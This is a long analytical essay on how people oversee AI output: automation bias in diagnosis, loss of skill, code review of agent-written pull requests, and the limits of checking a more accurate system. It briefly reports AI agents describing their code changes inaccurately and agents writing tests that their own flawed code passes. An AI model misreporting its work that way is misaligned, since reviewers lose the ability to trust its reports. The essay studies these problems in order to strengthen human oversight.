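It also showed that the second opinion can lose its independence. Doctors who judged first gave their answers to the AI before it produced its own analysis. In 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis repeated all of the doctor's initial diagnoses, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Doctors could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. A designer can prevent the problem by withholding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has finished its analysis.

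People don't always stand by a judgment they have recorded. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before seeing the answers of an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. The researchers didn't plant any of CORA's errors. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31. Physicians kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

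The citations may not have caused all of that difference, since a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. CORA also helped more often than it harmed, correcting 110 answers and spoiling 23. But if a citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, reviewers need time to check whether the source supports the answer.

The balance of helpful to harmful changes was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts judged whether more than 25 per cent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. After seeing AI advice, they changed a right judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments and a wrong one to a right one in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

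### Warnings and explanations

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested whether telling people about a system's failures makes them rely on it less. Participants searched mammograms with computer marks, some of which were wrong. In the first experiment, telling them about the drawbacks of computer-aided detection had no effect. In the second, a stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced over-reliance, and it did so again in a third experiment where cancers were rarer. A brief disclaimer that AI can make mistakes is closer to the warning that failed. General knowledge of AI's weaknesses is not enough either, since the doctors in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of training.

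Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. When an AI interprets a contract, a link to the exact sentence is therefore more likely to help the reviewer than a fluent paragraph about why the interpretation is correct.

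A warning about a specific case can direct attention to where it is needed. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

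The doctors received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also gives the doctor a second automated system to rely on. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green beside a wrong answer, and the doctor will have even less reason to question that answer.

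## Reviewing or taking over work one did not do

Reviewers who stay alert and are willing to disagree with a system can still miss its errors because they know too little about the case. Someone who did the work remembers what they tried, what they ruled out and what they expected to happen next. A reviewer has only the result, and someone who takes over from automation has only the current readings.

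### Working storage

Bainbridge distinguished working storage, an operator's running picture of the process, from the short-term memory people use for a telephone number. Working storage holds conclusions the operator has drawn about the process and will need later, including what they plan to do next. Suppose an operator opened a valve ten minutes ago and expects the temperature to rise. If it stays steady, the operator knows something is wrong. A colleague who has just taken over sees the same steady temperature and has no reason to worry.

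An operator who takes over from automation is in the same position as a colleague who takes over someone else's work. Bainbridge called this a paradox because automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the process can do.

Automation can also hide signs of a fault from operators. If a tank is leaking, an automatic controller may keep the level steady by pumping in more liquid, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor the variables they control for unusual changes.

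Later researchers studied a similar idea called situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the program failed, slower decisions were associated with poor situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

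Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. If they are right, showing reviewers more information will not fully solve the problem, because people take in information differently when they have to use it to make a decision.

### More automation, harder takeovers

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An alarm that points out an abnormal reading is a low degree. A program that also diagnoses the fault is a higher one, and one that chooses the repair is higher still.

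The researchers measured the relationship with a rank correlation. A value of 1 means the outcome always rose as the degree of automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
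| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve performance in normal operation and worsen it after a failure. The harm after a failure seemed greatest when the automation moved from interpreting information to choosing what to do, where the correlation was −0.90. However, only two of the six studies in that comparison measured performance after a failure, so the comparison is weak evidence for a sharp threshold.

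The correlations also don't show how large the effects were, because the researchers ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly. Results also varied; in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, situation awareness improved as automation increased. Most participants were students doing simplified tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in complex workplaces.

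### What a code reviewer has to reconstruct

Software developers now face this problem every day. A developer usually proposes a change to a program as a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove. A colleague reads it, asks questions and approves it before it becomes part of the program. AI agents write a growing share of these changes.

Suppose an agent speeds up a website by saving customers' account details for an hour instead of looking them up each time. Even if every changed line is correct, the reviewer has to work out whether another part of the program needs up-to-date details, what happens when a customer closes an account within the hour, and whether there was a simpler way to speed up the site. A human author would probably have thought about some of this and could answer questions, but the developer who instructed the agent may know no more than the reviewer.

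*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, identifies this as a break with a basic assumption of code review, that someone can explain and maintain each change. Respondents said they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving AI-written changes, and were more likely to withhold approval if they were still unsure. These answers are self-reported, and a reviewer with a long queue may act differently.

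Poor understanding of the code also matters after approval, because someone has to take over when the program breaks. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt they could fix such problems faster when they knew the code deeply.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

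| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. A more cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that using AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46.

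The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment.

The percentages understate how much code people stopped checking. Before the target, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had grown to about 310, of which about 99 had no human review. Unreviewed changes had grown roughly ninefold, and the typical change was larger.

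A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read everything and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also didn't seem to treat AI-written changes more casually than others. Those changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion than other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. Reviews probably became thinner more because of the volume of work than because reviewers especially trusted AI.

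Timing alone is a poor guide to how carefully people review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from every AI agent studied on the code-sharing site GitHub went through faster on average than human ones. The comparison included different kinds of changes, some of which may need less discussion.

Other evidence points to a shortage of attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people wrote fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, 2025) found that after the AI assistant Copilot arrived, core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and produced 19 per cent less of their own. Writing less code could weaken review in the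 long run, because reviewers learn how a program works partly by writing code.

### What flat revert rates show

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if reviewers had let many more serious errors through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within one or two weeks.

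These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Much of the lost human review may have been catching few serious errors, or automated review may have caught them instead.

A developer can revert a change only after someone notices the problem, and some faults take months to appear. Teams may also fix a bad change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. They also had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

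Revert rates are an even weaker measure of whether people understand the program. A team can run code that nobody understands and go a long time without reverting any of it. The team may not discover its lack of understanding until it needs to repair or change something the AI cannot handle.

### Testing whether people understand their code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

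The students with the agent built more accurate games in less time than the students with the chatbot, but understood their games much less well. Their comprehension scores were more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, so the average student in the chatbot group outscored roughly four out of five students in the agent group.

The researchers then took the agent away and asked everyone to add features to their game with only the chatbot, which resembles taking over someone else's work. The agent group did slightly better, but it had started with better code, and once the researchers allowed for that, it did worse. An organisation could easily overlook such a loss of understanding, because good code makes up for it at first.

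Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62 per cent for those who accepted them automatically. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average. However, only seven students reviewed file by file and six accepted changes automatically, and those who reviewed file by file already knew more about web programming.

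Students who worked with the agent reported understanding their code less well, and such ratings partly matched the test results. The students still preferred the agent, so telling people that they understand less may do little to change how they work.

Professional reviewers might do better than students working on a small game for course credit, or they might do worse, since their programs are far larger and they often review changes they did not request. The experiment measured knowledge of one particular program, whereas experiments on learning to program with AI test whether people gain skills they can use elsewhere.

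### Engineers at an AI company

In August 2025, the AI developer Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with its AI model, Claude. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. One employee worried less about being unable to work without AI than about being unable to use it safely.

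Some employees spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to make sense of code they had not written. Others missed the learning that came from doing the work themselves. Someone who tracks down a difficult fault reads a lot of irrelevant code, but meanwhile, as one engineer put it, "you're building a model of how the system works". Claude often goes directly to the fault, so the engineer finishes sooner but learns less that would help with the next one.

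Not everyone was worried. One engineer thought lost skills would come back if needed, and another doubted programming would ever return to the way it had been. Several compared the change to earlier ones, such as when programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand. The comparison is limited because the tools that took over memory management follow fixed rules, while an agent may interpret the same request in different ways.

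The survey is evidence of what worried Anthropic's engineers, but it did not measure how much skill they had lost, and the company did not test anyone's ability to find errors. Anthropic sells the product in question, the answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part.

The survey is also old by the standards of the field. At the time, more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August 2026 Anthropic classed 26 per cent of its research and development work as led by Claude, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

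### Smaller changes, stated reasons and tests

Smaller changes give reviewers less to reconstruct. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students in the agent group understood their code better when the main file was shorter. But dividing a large change into ten small ones creates ten reviews, and a reviewer who sees each piece separately may miss a fault in how the pieces fit together. Smaller changes help most when each makes sense by itself and the total amount of code doesn't grow.

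Agents can also describe what they changed and why, which gives the reviewer a starting point, but the description may be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compares agents' descriptions with their code. Of 23,247 pull requests, 406 had a serious mismatch, or just under 2 per cent. Developers accepted 28.3 per cent of these, or about 115, compared with 80.0 per cent of the others.

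Even an accurate description may leave out the alternatives the agent rejected or the assumptions it made. A record of those decisions, with links to the relevant code, would supply more of the missing working storage than a summary of the finished change. It is less certain that comments in the code help. Balepur and colleagues found that students whose code had proportionally more comments understood it less well, but they did not vary the comments experimentally, so something else may explain the result.

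Tests let reviewers check what a program does without understanding every line. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In the website example, a test could close an account and check that the site immediately stops showing it as open. Unlike a formal proof, a test covers only the cases someone chose. If an agent misunderstands the request and then writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass every test and still be wrong. The reviewer should therefore decide what the important tests are, preferably before seeing the code.

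A second AI can also review the change, but this may not give people more time to understand it. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up.

### Keeping people in the decisions

The most direct remedy is for people to make some of the decisions while the work is in progress. A developer could choose the overall design, approve the agent's plan before it writes anything, and write the most critical part by hand. Endsley and Kiris found that people kept more awareness when they had more control, which supports this approach.

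The same benefit may also exist in programming. Students who translated the requirements into technical instructions for the agent answered 74 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly on average, compared with 65 per cent for those who copied the requirements. The two groups had similar background knowledge, but only nine students wrote technical instructions, and they may have been more engaged from the start.

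Organisations could also test whether this involvement produces understanding. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent experts without help from AI. If they cannot, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work. If a quarter of projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has yet shown that such audits prevent errors, and staff might prepare for the interview without having understood the work when they approved it. To address this, staff would get little notice and be asked what they knew at the time.

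All these measures slow the work down. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise, a person who disagrees with a decision cannot trace how the computer reached it.

The figures from He and colleagues give a rough idea of how much requiring human review would limit output, even if review meant only a written comment, which is a much lower standard than full understanding. For every 39 pull requests that received a written human comment before the target, about 65 did by April 2026. If the company had insisted on comments for the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers could not have written any more than they did, its total output could have grown to only about 1.7 times the earlier level instead of 3.1 times.

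Some companies have decided not to have people review AI-written code. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." That may be reasonable for a temporary tool whose failure would do little harm, and engineers at Anthropic also said they readily delegated throwaway code. Skipping review is much harder to justify for a payment system or medical software, where someone may have to find and repair a fault while people are depending on the program.

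## Whether people trained with AI learn enough to check it

Staying involved in a project helps reviewers only if they know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Many people who review AI output today learned to program, read scans or draft contracts before AI could do much of that work, much as the operators Bainbridge described had once worked manually. People now entering these jobs may never learn those skills if AI does the work during their training, a problem known as never-skilling.

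Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it considers, because someone who used to do well in assessments starts to do worse. Someone who never had the skill has no earlier results to compare with, so researchers have to compare people who trained with AI to similar people who trained without it.

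### How practice teaches people to recognise errors

In Bainbridge's account, operators learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. In the same way, a trainee programmer might expect a program to sort names alphabetically, run it, and find that it puts all the names starting with lowercase letters after those starting with capitals. Once they find the cause, they are more likely to notice the same fault in someone else's code.

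AI can interrupt this process at several points. If it writes the code, the trainee doesn't try to write it. If it corrects the code as the trainee types, they never see what their mistake would have done. If the trainee pastes an error message into a chatbot and gets back a repaired program, they have seen the mistake but may not know what caused it.

The trainee's work can look good in all these cases. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the quality of the work people produce with AI from what they learn. She defines learning as the change in a person's unaided ability over a period of AI use. Earlier research on learning found that performance during practice can improve while learning does not, and that practice that feels harder often has more lasting effects. An employer therefore can't use the work trainees hand in with AI's help to judge how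 much they are learning.

### Mathematics students in Turkey

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

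Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor version, which was given the correct solutions and the teachers' list of common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. For each chatbot, the table shows the average score of the students without AI plus the chatbot's estimated effect. The results come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

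| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored about 50 per cent higher in practice than students with only their books, but 5.4 percentage points lower in the exam, a relative fall of 17 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 10 percentage points. The tutor chatbot more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Its safeguards seem to have prevented the harm, but they did not help students learn more than they would have from their books.

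Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mostly used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, but students do not seem to have learned wrong methods from it. Where it often got the logic of a problem wrong, students did much worse on that problem in practice but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. If they had studied its faulty solutions, they should have repeated the mistakes in the exam.

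The practice scores also suggest that students working with AI have trouble checking it. For a problem whose logic the chatbot always got wrong, the estimates imply that students who had it scored about nine points lower than students who did not. They could not recognise a wrong answer, and they had handed the chatbot the practice that could have taught them to do so. They had also learned less than the students without AI but thought they had learned just as much.

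### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship programme. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web.

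Afterwards, all the programmers took a quiz on Trio without using AI. It tested whether they could find faults, read code and understand the main concepts, which are skills that reviewers need. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code, because syntax errors are easy to correct with AI or a web search.

The AI group's average score was 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper reports this as 17 per cent, and Anthropic gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent. With so few participants, the data are consistent with a loss of anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, whereas four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

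The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. This fits the idea that people learn to recognise errors by making and fixing them. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result.

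More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and at every level of experience, those who worked without AI scored higher on average. Never-skilling can therefore affect experienced staff whenever they have to learn something new.

### Which ways of using AI preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

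| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
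| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent on the quiz, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the other rows averaged about 33 per cent. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. The people who repeatedly asked the assistant to find or fix faults took the longest and learned the least, so time spent working with AI isn't a good sign of learning.

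The participants chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts. The groups are also very small. The table does not show that telling trainees to ask for explanations would raise their scores to 69 per cent, though it is a good source of ideas for experiments.

The experiment was also short, and the programmers took the quiz right after the tasks. They had less reason to learn Trio than a new employee would, because they received a flat fee of $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, to harm learning more. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

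The researchers also found it hard to keep people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were not supposed to use it did so anyway. In the second, about a quarter did, despite a warning. A training programme that relies on trainees to follow a similar rule may have the same problem.

### Results from other experiments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar loss with simpler material. In the first experiment, 354 people solved fraction problems, and those with AI could type "answer?" to get a solution. They then had to solve further problems alone. According to Fan, the average loss in unaided performance across trials with 1,222 people in total was about 0.42 standard deviations, which means that the average person who had used AI scored lower than about 66 per cent of those who had not.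 The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Fan also describes Barcaui (2025), in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying a topic. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The loss can therefore last for weeks, at least for knowledge that people have had no reason to use since.

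Other experiments found no harm, or a benefit. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with AI advice and then without it. Without it, they did not play reliably better or worse than people who had never had the advice. Advised players who had explained their reasoning aloud on at least 40 per cent of their turns did better than the people who had never had advice. But those who had played best with AI tended to play worse without it (a correlation of −0.31), so a manager who chose reviewers by their assisted results could easily choose the wrong people.

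Contractor and Reyes (2026), whose experiment Fan also summarises, found the clearest benefit from access to an ordinary AI assistant. They tested 211 people under supervision and without the assistant, and those who had used it earlier scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

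Few experiments have tested whether people get better at checking claims. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which people judged claims with AI over several weeks. They were more accurate with its help, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new claims right after using AI fell over the weeks. Checking claims with AI may therefore be poor training for checking them alone.

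### Endoscopists who trained with AI

The most encouraging evidence about professionals comes from a hospital study in Poland. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) software to three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. The study examined the records of each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training.

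| | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Colonoscopies with a sessile lesion | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Colonoscopies with an advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Time spent withdrawing the endoscope | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Never-skilling would lead doctors who trained with the software to find fewer growths without it, the opposite of this result. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the alerts worked as feedback. A trainee who must examine every marked spot, including the many false alarms, may form a habit of inspecting the bowel thoroughly. The longer withdrawal time would fit this explanation, but data on withdrawal time were missing for 38 per cent of the colonoscopies.

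The study tests the effect of training on doctors, and six doctors are too few to rule out luck, however many patients each one sees. The paper gives a confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points for the difference in adenoma detection, but describes no adjustment for the fact that each doctor examined 1,000 of the 6,000 patients. There are 20 ways to assign six doctors to two training groups of three, and two of them put the three doctors with the highest detection rates in the same group. So even if all three who trained with CADe had higher rates than the other three, a split that complete, in one direction or the other, would occur by chance one time in ten if the training made no difference.

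The researchers also used existing records instead of randomly assigning trainees to a method. The doctors had several mentors, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees found more adenomas when their supervisors had high detection rates. Nobody knows how well the six doctors detected adenomas during training. The two groups of patients were very similar, so differences between the doctors or their mentors are a more likely explanation than differences between the patients.

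The less experienced Norwegian doctors in the study by Pedersen and colleagues had no clear gain or loss after using CADe. The two studies give reason to doubt that CADe necessarily prevents trainees from learning to find growths, but they are too small to show that it helps.

Trainees' good results with AI could lead to harm if hospitals misinterpret them. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, found that trainees at an Austrian hospital detected adenomas in 42.9 per cent of colonoscopies with CADe, about the same as experts using it. Earlier trainees without the software detected them in 21.5 per cent. Bernhofer and colleagues suggest that AI might let trainees work without constant direct supervision earlier in their training. But they did not test the trainees without the software, and a supervisor can teach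 things that CADe cannot, such as when to go back and look behind a fold.

### Feedback on an attempt, or a replacement for it

The best explanation for the mixed results is that people learn more when AI responds to their attempts than when it makes the attempt for them. Students learned less when a chatbot gave them answers, but not when it gave them hints. An even clearer example is an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2026), from Fan's review. The 968 participants practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

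How much people use AI seems to matter less than how much they still think for themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. But their later performance was more closely related to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked.

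Colonoscopy training only partly fits this explanation. Trainees using CADe still make most of the attempt themselves, but the software may spot a growth first, as it usually did in the video experiment by Troya and colleagues. Its mark then replaces the trainee's attempt to find that growth instead of giving feedback on it. A version for trainees could wait a few seconds before showing its mark, so that trainees would find out whether they had missed something and patients would still benefit from the software.

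Researchers have not yet established the explanation. Fan points out that they have randomly assigned people to different kinds of assistant, but never to different amounts of thinking. People can ignore a hint or study a complete answer closely. The tutor chatbot in Turkey also had the correct solutions, so its advantage may not have come from the hints alone.

More effort is not always better. Fan also describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which those who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect. Beginners often did not know what to do with the prompts. Trainees may therefore need to see a worked solution before they can make a useful attempt.

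### Where future reviewers will get their experience

Junior staff have traditionally learned by doing simple work that someone needed anyway. A trainee lawyer who summarises a hundred contracts learns to recognise unusual clauses, and the firm gets the summaries. If AI writes the summaries, the firm still gets them but the trainee loses the practice.

Employers also gain most in the short term by giving AI to the workers who still have the most to learn. Shen and Tamkin note that less experienced and less skilled workers tended to benefit most from AI in studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing.

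Fan cites research that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. These declines do not show that expertise is disappearing. The number of future reviewers depends on how many people enter a profession and how much each of them learns. Hiring figures from these firms give only a partial count of the people entering, since someone turned down by one firm may learn the same work elsewhere. The figures also do not measure how much juniors learn. A firm could hire as many as before and train none of them well enough to catch AI's mistakes.

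The number of cases a trainee handles also doesn't fully show how much they have learned. The Polish trainees had to complete at least 500 colonoscopies, but such a requirement doesn't measure how many growths a trainee found unaided. In the Trio experiment, the AI group completed more of the tasks but learned less from them. A training programme would find out more about what trainees have learned by regularly testing them without AI.

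The closest large-scale evidence comes from education. Fan describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT was released, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. They remembered less in supervised tests, while their unsupervised results improved. This is the pattern we would expect if people handed in better work but learned less. However, other changes over the same period may have contributed, and students are not trainee professionals.

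A shortage of skilled reviewers would take a long time to appear. If careers last 30 years and reviewers retire at a steady rate, about two thirds of those working today will still be reviewing in ten years. Their skill could keep the overall quality of review high even if few newcomers can recognise an error. The experiments so far do not show whether newcomers will learn to recognise errors, since none followed junior doctors, lawyers or programmers through years of training.

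Employers could replace some of the lost practice with old cases whose outcome they know. A junior radiologist could write a report on a scan from last year, then compare it with the AI's report and with what the surgeon found. The trainee still makes an attempt and gets feedback, and the teacher can include rare errors that a trainee might not meet for years. Sessions with AI switched off would add practice on current work. Either way, the employer must pay for hours that produce nothing it can sell, whereas the work juniors used to do paid for at least part of their training.

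## Checking a system that is better than its checker

Training can make someone a better reviewer without making them as good as the system they review. Companies install automatic control because it outperforms the operator, so Bainbridge considered this gap "a more serious irony" than the difficulty of staying alert.

Bainbridge saw two obstacles to checking such a system. The first is that the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which is hard when the right values keep changing, as in a batch process whose temperature must follow a set course. Special training or displays can help. The second affects even an expert. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable,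 and Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". If the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for accepting some of its decisions and rejecting others.

Bainbridge's argument applies to a person who has to keep up with the computer and judge its decisions using the same kind of reasoning the computer replaced. Reviewers are in a better position if they have more time, have information the system lacks, or can test an answer without working it out themselves.

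### When the reviewer and the system disagree

Suppose a system and a reviewer each check 100 scans for fractures. The system is right 95 per cent of the time and the reviewer 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, meaning the reviewer is as likely to be wrong on the scans the system gets wrong as on the others.

Suppose a system answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, its reviewer answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, on average, only the system is right in 19 (0.95 × 0.20) and only the reviewer is right in 4 (0.05 × 0.80), so the system is right in 19 of their 23 disagreements. In one more case both are wrong, and the review cannot reveal the error because they agree.

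| System's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy | Disagreements in 100 cases | System right | Reviewer right | Accuracy if the reviewer always overrules | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 23 | 19 | 4 | 80% | 99% |
| 95% | 70% | 32 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 70% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 20.6 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 99.8% |

A reviewer who overrules the system whenever they disagree reduces its accuracy from 95 per cent to their own 80. If the reviewer's accuracy falls to 70 per cent, perhaps through deskilling, they disagree more often and are right in 11 per cent of disagreements, down from 17. Overruling a better system is also riskier, because the reviewer is right in fewer than one disagreement in 25 when the system is right 99 per cent of the time.

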